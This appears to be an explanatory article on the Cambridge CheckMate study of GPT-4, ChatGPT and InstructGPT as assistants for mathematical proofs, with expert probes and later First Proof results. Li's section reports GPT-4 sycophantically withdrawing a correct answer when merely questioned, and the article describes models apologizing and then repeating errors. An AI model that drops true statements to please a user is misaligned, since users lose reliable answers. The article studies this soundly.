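# The Cambridge study of language models as mathematical assistants (CheckMate, PNAS 2024)

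## What was the study, and why did its authors think benchmarks were not enough?

In April 2023 a team led from the University of Cambridge asked people with mathematical training to try to prove undergraduate theorems with help from an AI language model, and to rate each of its responses. The participants worked with three OpenAI models and did not know which one they were using. Separately, three experts tested the strongest of these models, GPT-4, at length. The team posted its paper as a preprint in June 2023, revised it that November, and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2024. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who want to know how well a model assists people should evaluate it while people use it.

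The paper has fourteen authors. Sarah Collins (2024), in *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*, writes that they include computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Besides machine-learning researchers, the team includes Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; William Hart, a number theorist; Timothy Gowers, a pure mathematician with a Fields Medal; and Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics, where people write proofs in a programming language so that a computer can check them. The team released CheckMate, the open-source web platform it built for the experiment, and MathConverse, a dataset of 261 exchanges with their ratings, where each exchange is one participant's query and the model's response.

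### The models, and the usual way of testing them

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and returns more text. The same prompt can produce different responses because the program usually picks its words partly at random. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow written instructions, using feedback from human raters, but had not tuned it for conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat model, in November 2022, and the study used the version called gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, only weeks before the experiment.

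None of the models tested was strong at mathematics. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed well below the level of a graduate student overall. They found GPT-4 usable for undergraduate mathematics and ChatGPT useful mainly for looking up facts. The undergraduate theorems in the Cambridge experiment were therefore near the limit of what the best available model could do.

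Developers mostly compared such models on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers on which a model is scored without a human user. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes how testers usually run the system on many instances of a task, score each one (say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and combine the scores into a few summary numbers such as percentage accuracy. In mathematics, one widely used example was MATH, a collection of competition problems. Frieder and colleagues point out that each MATH problem has a single answer a few characters long, so a program can check it and ignore the working. Mathematicians still build fixed tests for today's much stronger models. Ruhr University Bochum's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026) describes a test in which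 49 mathematicians tried current models on 100 problems, and only two remained unsolved.

### From single answers to conversations

One reason not to rely on benchmarks alone is that a summary number can hide where a system fails. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Similarly, a student of topology can't learn from an average over mathematical questions how often the model gets topology right.

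This objection to averaging, however, concerns how results are reported, and would not by itself make CheckMate necessary. Testers can meet it without involving users by publishing the result for every question, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. By one count they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

Studying how people use an assistant does require human participants. A person chooses the first query, reads the response and reacts to it, often several times. Some participants in the Cambridge experiment pasted in the whole theorem. Others asked what "nullity" means in linear algebra, or wanted help with one step. When a response looked wrong, some objected and some asked the model why it had done what it did. In a static benchmark, the designer chooses every question beforehand, and usually nobody responds to the model's answer.

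*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* therefore concludes in its abstract that static pairs of inputs and outputs are not enough to decide which model is best for interactive use, or how that choice varies with the setting. Two models with the same benchmark score may respond differently when a user points out an error in a proof. One may fix the step, while the other apologizes and repeats the mistake. A failed proof also doesn't show whether the model could have supplied the one definition that a particular student lacked. And a professor who spots errors at once may find a model useful even if it would mislead a beginner.

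Benchmark designers could close part of this gap. They could write a fixed test of definitions, for example, but only after watching students and learning that they ask for definitions. Follow-up queries are harder to test because each one depends on the response before it. A saved conversation with GPT-4 makes a poor test for another model, which might have answered the first query in a way that never led to the second.

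### Why the team chose informal proof

Although CheckMate can host conversations on other subjects, the team chose informal proof, which is written in ordinary mathematical prose and judged by readers rather than a proof-checking program. Collins and colleagues call this domain special because it has a formal notion of correctness at its core, although people write most of its statements in natural language. Raters can therefore judge correctness against a definite standard, which they can't do for an essay or a poem. Collins and colleagues add that mathematics is itself an interactive practice, and that earlier work had shown language models doing better at mathematical tasks when they get feedback on their own output, a benefit that a test allowing only one answer per question cannot show.

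Simple automatic grading also works poorly on proofs written in prose. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. In *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a system that wrote proofs in the style of ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and their catalog of errors illustrates the problem. An even integer *x* equals 2*k* for some integer *k*. If a proof has 2*k* + 1 instead of 2*k*, the step is false, but the proof shares almost as many words with the reference as before. A correct proof can also score low because it is written differently from the reference. Their system produced a correct proof that an even integer plus 5 is odd, and it looked very different from the ProofWiki version, which itself contained an error.

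Word overlap is also a poor measure of helpfulness. Welleck and colleagues note that an incorrect statement can still help someone, for instance by hinting at the right theorem or kind of argument to use.

Their own numbers complicate the case against automatic scores, though. Across four versions of the proof-writing setup, one measure of text overlap correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of whole-proof correctness and at 0.90 with ratings of usefulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But four versions are very few, and a score can rank systems correctly on average while misjudging individual proofs. For the usefulness of single steps, the correlation fell to 0.65. The method also requires a reference proof, which is little help in scoring the reply when a participant asks what a symbol in the last response meant. So when Collins and colleagues claim that automatic metrics capture neither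 correctness nor helpfulness satisfactorily, they are more convincing about conversations than about ranking programs that write complete proofs.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the method can be traced to earlier work. In a 2022 study, Welleck and colleagues had already collected separate ratings of correctness and usefulness. They recruited 15 mathematics students at the University of Washington, who went through generated proofs one step at a time and then scored each proof as a whole. The students judged 32% of the proofs from the best version of the system correct and 45% useful. But they could not ask the system to explain a step or try again. Welleck and colleagues said a real assistant would need the kind of flexible dialogue a human teacher offers.

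The interactive part came largely from Stanford. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 records of people using four models for five tasks, including crosswords and multiple-choice quizzes. They called each record an interaction trace, and the Cambridge paper uses the same term for a conversation, meaning all the exchanges between one participant and one model on one problem. Lee and colleagues also argued that evaluation should include the view of the person who used the model, whereas standard practice relied on outside judges or automatic scores. CheckMate follows them by having participants rate their own conversations.

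The Stanford study went further than the Cambridge one by comparing models' scores with and without users. On nutrition questions, the model with the worst accuracy alone was the best assistant. On questions about US foreign policy, the model Jumbo did worst alone and Davinci did best, yet people did better with Jumbo's help than with Davinci's. Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority.

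Two of the Cambridge paper's authors, Simon Frieder and Thomas Lukasiewicz, had previously worked on a large static evaluation. With Pinchetti and others, they assembled 709 mathematical prompts and collected 1,636 expert ratings of responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They deliberately excluded follow-up dialogue, reasoning that users would prefer not to need a long one. CheckMate was a way to study what users do when the first response falls short.

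Burnell and colleagues published their article in *Science* in the same month as the experiment, and Tenenbaum is an author of both the article and the CheckMate paper. The CheckMate paper's criticism of summary numbers comes from the article, but the article is about how to report results, and its recommendations do not cover studies with users.

### How far the argument goes

Static benchmarks are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them when a new model comes out, and the answer key does not depend on the mood or knowledge of the person asking. They save the most when answers are short. Proofs need expert graders with or without a conversation, and Frieder and colleagues produced 1,636 ratings for their study. But a user study also requires researchers to recruit people and collect new conversations for every new model. The Cambridge team relied on volunteers and received 25 entries.

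Users' ratings raise a further problem, since a person who needs help with a proof is poorly equipped to judge whether the help is correct. The crossword solvers in the study by Lee and colleagues clearly preferred one model, but its help significantly raised their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this problem applies to their own participants, and suggest sending the conversations to outside graders as a next step. Their general reply to such objections is that researchers need both interactive evaluation and "classical, static-snapshot evaluation."

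Researchers still want tests that reflect how models are used, even though the three models in the study have been superseded. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on safety testing in transportation, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering, and its first lesson is that metrics must be applicable to real-world performance. In 2026 a team of mathematicians ran First Proof, which Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes as an attempt to evaluate AI's usefulness for research-level mathematics. In the second round, the team reported how many of ten questions each model got right. That score is a far better proxy for usefulness than a score on school competition problems, but it still doesn't measure usefulness directly.

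How much of this argument to accept depends on which of two claims is meant. The strong claim is that the model with the higher benchmark score may well be the worse assistant. To show this, researchers have to test the same models on a static benchmark and in a user study, and find that the ranking changes. Lee and colleagues did so and found some cases. The main text by Collins and colleagues reports no static benchmark results to compare with the participants' ratings, and participants, unsurprisingly, most often preferred GPT-4, the newest model.

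The weaker claim is that benchmarks are incomplete. Even if scores rank the models correctly, a user may not learn from them what to ask, when to give up or which responses to distrust. Some of the paper's language is closer to the strong claim, as when it calls interactive evaluation essential for understanding what models can do. But the paper ultimately argues for the weaker claim, which is the one its design could support. This incompleteness may matter little to a buyer who wants one model for every purpose, but it matters much more to a lecturer deciding whether first-year students should use the model for their proofs.

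## How was the experiment run, and what did the ratings show?

Each participant in CheckMate first chose one of six topics: algebra, group theory, linear algebra, number theory, probability theory or topology. The team had taken nine problems per topic from ProofWiki, 54 in all, including both famous theorems and textbook exercises. One problem was to prove that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. Before talking to a model, participants rated their confidence in solving the problem alone on a scale from 0 to 6.

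The participant then typed queries into a chat window below the problem and could continue for up to 20 exchanges. The team gave no examples of what to ask, because it wanted to see what people would ask unprompted. The model could not see the problem unless the participant typed it in. Some participants didn't realize this, despite the instructions.

After the conversation, the participant rated each response for correctness and helpfulness. The correctness rating measures how mathematically sound the response is, from 1 (completely incorrect or nonsensical) to 6 (completely correct), with 3 for at least one critical error or several small ones. A 0 means that the response has no mathematical content, as when a model replies to a thank-you, and the team left these responses out of most of its analysis. The helpfulness rating measures how much the response would help someone solve the problem,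 from 0 (actively harmful) to 6 (definitely helpful), with 3 for a response unlikely to help or hurt.

The participant did the same with the other two models, each time on a new problem from the same topic so that nothing learned in one conversation would carry over to the next. CheckMate shuffled the order of the models and hid their names. The participant then reviewed the three conversations and ranked the models as assistants from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), with ties allowed. Participants could choose to do more rounds, up to nine problems in total.

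### Settings and participants

The study ran from 7 to 24 April 2023. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, to 0, so they almost always chose the most likely next word. The team also capped each response at 512 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 400 words. The cap cut some responses off mid-proof, and a few participants had to ask the model to "continue."

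The team wrote down its questions before collecting any data and last changed them on 6 April, the day before the study opened, according to the project's GitHub page (collinskatie, *CheckMate*). Collins and colleagues describe everything else they investigated as exploratory, meaning they thought of it after seeing the data.

All participants were unpaid volunteers, whom the team recruited through the mailing list of Cambridge's mathematics department, a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, and friends at universities such as MIT, Oxford and Vienna. Of the 25 entries, four came from mathematics undergraduates, seven from people with a bachelor's degree in the subject, four from people with a master's, four from people with a PhD and two from professors. The other four came from people who had never studied for a mathematics degree, though most of them probably knew some university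 mathematics.

Most participants were more advanced than the students who usually meet such problems. The team asked participants who already knew a proof to rate helpfulness as if they were undergraduates seeing the problem for the first time. That is hard to do, and the team worked against it by telling the models, in a standing instruction, that they were assisting a professional mathematician. One participant, after asking for a hint without much success, asked for a step-by-step solution and found it more helpful, but noted that it would leave a student nothing to think about. Collins and colleagues accept the limitation and recommend repeating the study with students who have not yet solved the problems.

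### How much data there is

The 25 entries may come from fewer than 25 people because, to protect privacy, the team stored nothing that would identify a returning visitor. Entries covered an average of 3.1 problems, or about one with each of the three models, and conversations averaged 3.4 exchanges, for a total of 261 exchanges in MathConverse. Slow responses may have discouraged people from doing more. The server was in the western United States, and people often complained that the study took too long to load.

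The 261 ratings are not independent, because each entry contributed about ten of them, and those ten share one person's standards, topic and way of asking. A margin of error that treated them as independent would be too narrow. Undergraduates gave a mean correctness rating of 3.1, while people with a master's degree gave 4.67. Collins and colleagues suggest that undergraduates are at a stage of their training that demands full rigor, whereas experienced mathematicians forgive a missing detail. They also warn that the groups are too small for firm conclusions. Each of these two groups had only four entries, so one harsh rater or one hard topic could produce much of the gap. Participants without any mathematics degree averaged 4.0, so leniency did not simply rise with training.

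The team decided against giving each participant an anonymous number to link repeat visits, because it feared that people would be less willing to take part, or would talk less freely, if they felt tracked. The MathConverse dataset does give each round of conversations a random label, so anyone who reanalyzes it can still group the exchanges by round.

### Which model did participants prefer?

Participants most often ranked GPT-4 first, and they generally preferred the two chat models to InstructGPT. Nobody ranked GPT-4 as the worst assistant. Collins and colleagues had expected this result.

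It rests on very few rankings. The preprint's appendix says in one place that 16 entries included a full round with rankings, and in another that there were 15 complete rankings. The team had to discard some others because participants had ranked models they never talked to. Five of the 15 contain ties, and Collins and colleagues list them in full:

| Tied ranking | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
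|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4 never gets a 3 in this list, which is consistent with the claim. But in ranking D the participant saw no difference between the models, so GPT-4 tied for worst as well as best. It was the sole favorite in only one of the five rankings. Fifteen rankings are also too few to rule out that some users would put GPT-4 last. If 10% of such rankings did so, a sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in five.

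Participants worked on a new problem with each model, which adds some noise. A participant may have preferred a model partly because it got the easier problem. Shuffling would even this out over hundreds of participants, but not reliably over 15 rankings.

### Ratings by topic

Ratings of individual responses varied a great deal by topic. The table gives the mean correctness rating, then the mean helpfulness rating, with the number of problems in parentheses.

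| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.00 / 4.00 (2) | 4.56 / 3.56 (4) | 3.71 / 3.14 (3) |
| Group theory | 1.77 / 1.85 (2) | 4.00 / 3.56 (2) | 3.83 / 3.50 (3) |
| Linear algebra | 3.11 / 2.78 (7) | 5.29 / 5.24 (6) | 5.65 / 5.47 (7) |
| Number theory | 3.16 / 2.21 (5) | 3.55 / 3.25 (6) | 3.15 / 3.54 (5) |
| Probability theory | 3.61 / 2.94 (5) | 4.20 / 3.44 (5) | 4.88 / 4.33 (6) |
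| Topology | 4.50 / 3.75 (3) | 4.73 / 3.91 (4) | 5.62 / 4.88 (3) |

GPT-4 did very well in linear algebra, averaging 5.65 for correctness and 5.47 for helpfulness. In number theory it averaged only 3.15 and 3.54, and its responses were no more correct than InstructGPT's. In the main text, Collins and colleagues describe GPT-4's helpfulness ratings as consistently high, which fits linear algebra much better than algebra or number theory. Each figure is based on only two to seven problems, so they rightly decline to draw conclusions about which model suits which topic.

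The number theory figures have a further problem, because two of the theorems were misstated. Hurwitz's theorem says that every irrational number has infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* within 1/(√5*q*²) of it. A copying error in the survey required *p* and *q* to be positive, which makes the statement false for negative numbers, since positive fractions cannot approach them. Tamref's Last Theorem, a joke on Fermat's, says that the equation *n*ˣ + *n*ʸ = *n*ᶻ has only one kind of integer solution, with *n* = 2. This error was already in the ProofWiki version, which did not exclude *n* = 0.

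The team learned of both errors after launch and left the problems in to see whether anyone would notice. It found no significant difference in how participants behaved on them. Experienced participants tended to supply the right conditions from memory, and some gave the model only the theorem's name, so their prompts didn't contain the error. When GPT-4 received the faulty Tamref statement, it either pointed out the solution at zero or specified that it was looking for non-trivial ones. On Hurwitz's theorem, all three models failed to correct the wrong condition or produce a good solution. These findings don't rule out an effect on the ratings, because a model that tries to prove a false statement is unlikely to earn a 6.

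### Correct and helpful are not quite the same

Across all exchanges, the correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Collins and colleagues conclude that a mathematical assistant has to be largely correct to be useful, and note that Welleck and colleagues had found a similar relationship.

The true link between correctness and helpfulness may be weaker than the correlation implies. The same person gave both ratings, one after the other, and someone annoyed by a false step may mark the response down on both scales. Some raters also tend to score higher than others on both scales, which raises the correlation even if no rater closely links the two qualities. The team asked for only two ratings per response to spare participants effort, and it warns that correlation doesn't show causation. A better test would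 have one group judge correctness and another judge helpfulness.

The two ratings did differ for some responses. One participant asked GPT-4 how to show that a linear transformation *U* between *n*-dimensional spaces has the same rank and nullity as its transpose. The rank is the dimension of the set of outputs, and the nullity is the dimension of the set of inputs that *U* sends to zero. These add up to the dimension of the input space by the rank-nullity theorem, which GPT-4 applied to both *U* and its transpose. This outline is usable, because once the ranks are known to be equal, subtracting them from *n* gives equal nullities. But GPT-4 justified the equal ranks by saying that *U* and its transpose have the same column space, which is false in general, and then gave another bad argument for the nullities before hitting the length limit. A student who knew which parts to keep could still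 have finished the proof. The participant rated the response 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness.

The paper's example of a correct but unhelpful response, rated 6 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness, is less convincing. A participant asked, "How should I go about finding such polynomial?" GPT-4 gave a long general recipe: determine the degree, list any known roots, use other information, and write out the result. Collins and colleagues present this response as too wordy. But the participant didn't say which polynomial they meant, and GPT-4 ended by asking for more information. The participant may have been one of those who thought the model could see the problem. A shorter response would have been quicker to read but still could not have answered the question.

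### What people asked

To study the queries, four of the authors sorted them into ten types. Four types account for over 90% of first queries: asking for a definition, asking a general question about the mathematics involved, pasting in the whole problem, and asking for a single step of the proof. The other six appeared mostly later in conversations:

- asking a clarifying question, such as whether a claim still holds when *p* is not prime
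- correcting the model outright
- correcting it indirectly, for example by doubting that a contraction is a homeomorphism
- asking what something in the response means, such as an unexplained symbol
- asking why the model took a step
- asking for an example

By the second query, participants were already correcting the model and asking it for reasons much more often. A test made only of opening queries would have missed most of the corrections. People who had rarely or never used AI systems were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or one step. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that people could learn to use the models better. But it is unclear from this comparison whether the experienced users' approach worked better, because people chose their own queries and worked on different problems. Only one author classified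 each query, with discussion of unclear cases, so it is hard to say how consistently another reader would sort them.

Ratings differed by type of query. Participants rated definitions among the most helpful responses, while the models handled corrections poorly. A theorem's fame seemed to have little effect on the ratings. The team counted Google results for each theorem's name, as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training text, and found no reliable correlation with either rating for any model.

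### When people gave up

Participants tended to stop when both ratings were above 4, which suggests that they had what they needed, or when both were below 2. The longest conversation had 12 exchanges, and the limit was 20. About a month later, the team asked some of the experienced participants why they had stopped. One stopped whenever improvement seemed unlikely, sometimes after a single very poor response. Another at first gave each model three queries, to be fair. Conversation length is therefore only a loose measure of how well a model was doing.

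Ratings generally fell as conversations went on, probably in part because people who got a good answer at once had no reason to continue. The later exchanges therefore come mostly from conversations that were already going badly.

In some of those conversations, a participant pointed out an error, the model apologized, and its next response repeated the error or contained a new one. After a few rounds, the participant gave up. Collins and colleagues call these "frustration cycles" and recommend that developers build models that incorporate corrections and communicate uncertainty to users. One participant reported stopping once convinced that the model would not accept and fix its mistakes, however long the conversation continued.

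### Accepting wrong answers

The team looked at participants who had rated their confidence in solving a problem alone at 3 ("may be able to solve") or lower, and found that some of them rated wrong responses "completely correct".

In one case the participant asked whether a polynomial of degree *n* over ℤₚ, the integers modulo a prime *p*, can have *n* + 1 roots. The model correctly answered no and gave a proof. The proof assumes that such a polynomial *f* has *n* + 1 different roots and defines *g* as the product of the factors (*x* − *a*), one for each root *a*. According to the model, *g* has degree *n* and equals zero everywhere, so *f* and *g* are the same polynomial, which is a contradiction.

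William Hart, the number theorist on the team, commented that *g* clearly has degree *n* + 1, since it is a product of *n* + 1 factors, and that he could not follow why *f* and *g* should be identical. Having *n* + 1 roots also does not make *g* zero everywhere. Modulo 5, for instance, (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) is zero at 1 and 2 but equals 2 at *x* = 3. A correct proof can start from the same product. Every root of *f* contributes a factor, so *g* must divide *f*, but a polynomial of degree *n* + 1 cannot divide a nonzero polynomial of degree *n*. A reader who knew or suspected that the answer was no could easily have accepted the argument.

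Collins and colleagues report a handful of such cases but no rate, so the study doesn't show how often unsure users accept false answers, or whether they do so more often than confident users. In a September 2023 talk, they again questioned the correctness ratings, with a slide that read "is correct really correct??" The outside graders the team proposes could calculate a rate from MathConverse, because it also records each participant's confidence.

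Experts had trouble checking responses too. One participant admitted to often being too lazy to check long proofs, and noticed a model's false estimate for a problem about rational approximation only in the final review of the conversation. Another compared the work to grading homework, which is easy when everything is right or wrong but harder when valid arguments are mixed with bad ones. When unsure, one participant looked up facts and proofs so that the study would not rest on mistaken ratings, while another tried to avoid outside sources. The same rating could therefore reflect very different amounts of checking.

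This especially affects the good ratings for definitions, because people usually ask for a definition when they don't know it. The participant who skipped long proofs said they had also been unsure whether the model's definitions were right. In another case Hart reviewed, an unsure participant gave full marks to a response that said a Hermitian matrix equals its transpose. It actually equals its conjugate transpose, which also replaces each entry with its complex conjugate, so the response was wrong for most Hermitian matrices with complex entries.

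## What errors did three experts find in GPT-4, and do today's models still make them?

In April and early May 2023, three of the paper's authors questioned GPT-4 at length, without a fixed script or rating scales. Number theorist William Hart and formal mathematics specialist Wenda Li started from problems in the survey, while Timothy Gowers made up his own. They changed problems, gave hints and challenged answers to see where the model failed. Unlike the unsure users in the survey, they could usually recognize a false step. The preprint's appendix contains their transcripts, so readers can check the experts' conclusions against them.

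This method shows what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. Li, for instance, presents the two most revealing problems of those tried. Collins and colleagues also warn that each expert's expectations may have influenced which questions they chose and how they interpreted the answers.

### Hart: algebra

Hart asked GPT-4 to show that 1 + *a*ⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when *n* and *m* are both greater than 1. GPT-4 began correctly, reasoning that *a* must be odd because 2ᵐ is even, and wrote *a* as 2*k* + 1. It then expanded (2*k* + 1)ⁿ to get *a*ⁿ = 1 + 2*kn* + 4*s* for some integer *s*, since all the terms after 2*kn* are divisible by 4. This impressed Hart, because GPT-4 seemed to be setting up a comparison of remainders after division by 4.

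GPT-4 then wrote 1 + 2*kn* + 4*s* = 2ᵐ. It had used the expression for *a*ⁿ as if it were 1 + *a*ⁿ, so the left side was too small by 1. The slip is easy to miss, and a reader who missed it would see an odd number set equal to an even one and think the theorem was proved. When Hart asked GPT-4 to check its work, it apologized and produced a new version containing the claim that 2*kn* is always divisible by 4, which is false when *k* and *n* are both odd. Further attempts contained other mistakes.

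Hart calls the overall strategy good and blames the algebra, but even with correct algebra the strategy works only for even *n*. The correct equation is 2 + 2*kn* + 4*s* = 2ᵐ. If *n* is even, the right side is divisible by 4 and the left side is not, so there is no solution. If *n* is odd, the left side can also be divisible by 4, as in 1 + 3³ = 28, so there is no contradiction. A proof for odd *n* needs the factorization 1 + *a*ⁿ = (*a* + 1)(*a*ⁿ⁻¹ − *a*ⁿ⁻² + … + 1). The second factor is a sum of *n* odd terms, so it is odd. For *a* > 1 it is also greater than 1, and an odd number greater than 1 cannot divide a power of 2. Smaller values of *a* are easy to rule out.

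GPT-4 did worse on the harder problem of showing that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + 4√(1 + …)))). Hart suggested working inward from the 3. Squaring gives 9 = 1 + 2*x*, so the next root must be 4. Then 16 = 1 + 3*y* gives 5, and 25 = 1 + 4*z* gives 6, which makes the pattern obvious. GPT-4 got 8, 31.5 and about 330.4, and reported that there was no simple pattern. It had multiplied by 1, 2 and 3 instead of 2, 3 and 4. A needless "1 ×" before the first root in Hart's prompt may have contributed to the error. But when he told GPT-4 that its equations were wrong, it apologized and set up a different wrong formula.

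For Hurwitz's theorem about approximating irrational numbers, GPT-4 sensibly used continued fractions, which produce a sequence of better and better approximations. Its argument needed some denominator in the sequence to be more than √5 times the one before. GPT-4 claimed that such a denominator always exists, and Hart objected that it had given no proof. The claim is false for the golden ratio, where the denominators are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. Each is at most twice the one before, and √5 is about 2.24.

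GPT-4 gave a nearly perfect proof of Euler's theorem, a standard result on remainders of powers. Hart suspected that this was because the proof appeared many times in the model's training text.

### Li: memorization and a withdrawn answer

Changing a problem should reveal whether a model has only memorized its proof. Li asked GPT-4 to prove that the logarithm of *a* to base *b* is irrational if *a* and *b* are positive integers and no positive whole power of *a* equals a positive whole power of *b*. GPT-4 supposed that the logarithm was a fraction *r*/*s*. Then *b*ʳ = *a*ˢ, which contradicts the condition on *a* and *b*.

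Li next asked whether the proof still works for positive real numbers. GPT-4 said yes and repeated the argument almost word for word, and Li accepted this as a valid generalization. It isn't one. No positive power of 1/2 equals a positive power of 2, yet the logarithm of 1/2 to base 2 is −1, which is rational. The proof breaks down because *r* can be negative. Li's very next question was whether the logarithm could be negative, and GPT-4 said yes, giving the base-2 logarithm of 1/4 as an example. That example refutes its previous answer, but Li moved on to another question. (Even the original exercise needs *a* to be greater than 1, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.)

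The second problem was to prove Chebyshev's inequality: for any positive *k*, the probability that a random quantity lies at least *k* standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/*k*². Instead of proving it, GPT-4 cited the same inequality with different letters. Li saw some understanding in the change of letters, though an answer copied from a memorized textbook entry would look the same.

Li's follow-up questions about particular values of *k* are better evidence, because few texts would contain them. GPT-4 accepted 2, √2 and √2 − 1, rejected √2 − 2 because it is negative, and accepted (√2 − 2)². It gave the last value as about 0.17 instead of about 0.34, but only the sign mattered.

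Li then asked GPT-4 whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is positive. GPT-4 apologized, said its correct statement was wrong, and gave the value as 0. In the same response, it calculated the value as 0.343 and concluded that the inequality applied after all. It gave a consistent answer only after Li asked why it had said 0.

This looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, although Li had only asked a question. Li hypothesizes that training on human feedback caused it, because such training mostly treats the human as right and so teaches the model to abandon a true statement when a person questions it. One exchange cannot confirm this. A test would need to compare the same model before and after that training.

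### Gowers: building examples

Gowers looked for questions that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data, so he asked for mathematical objects with odd combinations of properties and varied the properties until it failed. He once asked for a set of at least five primes whose size equals its smallest element. GPT-4 gave {5, 11, 17, 23, 29}, which is correct. Most mathematicians would take the first five primes from 5 upward, {5, 7, 11, 13, 17}, because the same method works for other sizes. GPT-4's set is a well-known example of evenly spaced primes, and Gowers concluded that GPT-4 tended to use ready-made examples.

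When Gowers changed "at least 5" to "at least 6", GPT-4 gave {7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23} and stated that the size, 6, equals the smallest element, 7. Adding 29 would have fixed this by making the size 7. Gowers replied that 6 does not equal 7. GPT-4 then treated "at least 6" as "exactly 6" and argued that no such set exists, because its smallest element would have to be 6, which is not prime.

Gowers also tried to trick GPT-4 with two integrals from −1 to 1. The integral of *x*³ cos *x* is zero because the function is odd, meaning its value at −*x* is minus its value at *x*, so the two halves cancel. GPT-4 eventually gave this reason. The integral of *x*² − 1/3 is also zero, but this function is even. When Gowers asked for a simple reason, GPT-4 again said the function was odd, and its proof contained the equation *x*² − 1/3 = −(*x*² − 1/3).

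Another question was whether some positive integer *n* makes *n* + *k* a multiple of *k* for every *k* from 1 to 100. Any common multiple of those numbers works. GPT-4 answered no, and after a hint gave the least common multiple minus 1. Gowers pointed out that *n* + 2 would then be odd. GPT-4 returned to its first answer, with a proof that treated every multiple of 3 as even. When Gowers suggested the least common multiple itself, GPT-4 correctly checked that it works for *k* = 1, 2 and 3, but still answered that it fails.

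Gowers saw a common pattern in such failures. GPT-4 gave an example first and justified it afterwards, whereas a mathematician would first work out what the example must look like. He noted that published mathematics usually follows GPT-4's order, because authors state an example and verify it without saying how they found it. Asking GPT-4 to describe a strategy first helped only a little.

For Gowers, this supported the "stochastic parrot" view that a language model imitates the form of a proof without understanding it. But he found some successes hard to dismiss as imitation. GPT-4 differentiated functions very competently, for example, which suggested some ability to generalize. It also combined two tricks to show that the sum of log(1 − 1/*r*) from *r* = 2 to *n* is log(1/*n*). When Gowers then asked for the sum of log(1/*m*(*m* + 1)), however, GPT-4 falsely rewrote each term as log((*m*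 + 1)/*m*), which gave it nearly the same sum as before. He concluded that it had probably seen the first question in training. Neither he nor Li could inspect the training text, so they could only guess at how much GPT-4 had memorized.

### First Proof

One way around this difficulty is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. The mathematicians behind First Proof collect such problems from researchers who have solved them in their own work. The first round, in February 2026, was informal and open to anyone. OpenAI explains in its *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people picked the best of several attempts. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), one of OpenAI's attempts seemed likely to be correct until experts criticized it.

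*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round, in which the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help after the start. The ten problems had human proofs of at most eight pages, and several leading models had already failed on all ten in preliminary tests. About 30 specialists reviewed the anonymous solutions much as they would journal articles, with at least two reports on each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that a specialist could obviously fix. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

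In October 2026 the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. They introduced negative scores so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one (First Proof's announcement of the results, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the underlying models.

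| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (no answer on 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra each solved two more problems than the same team's system had in June. ProofCouncil calls its models many times to break up a problem and check the work, which cost $1,888 for the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. Building a system around a model doesn't always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than the model did alone.

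### What newer models have overcome

School algebra and planning no longer hold back the best models as they did GPT-4. We can see this without repeating Hart's exact questions, because a research proof several pages long requires many correct calculations and intermediate results, and a single error like the one with 1 + *a*ⁿ could invalidate it.

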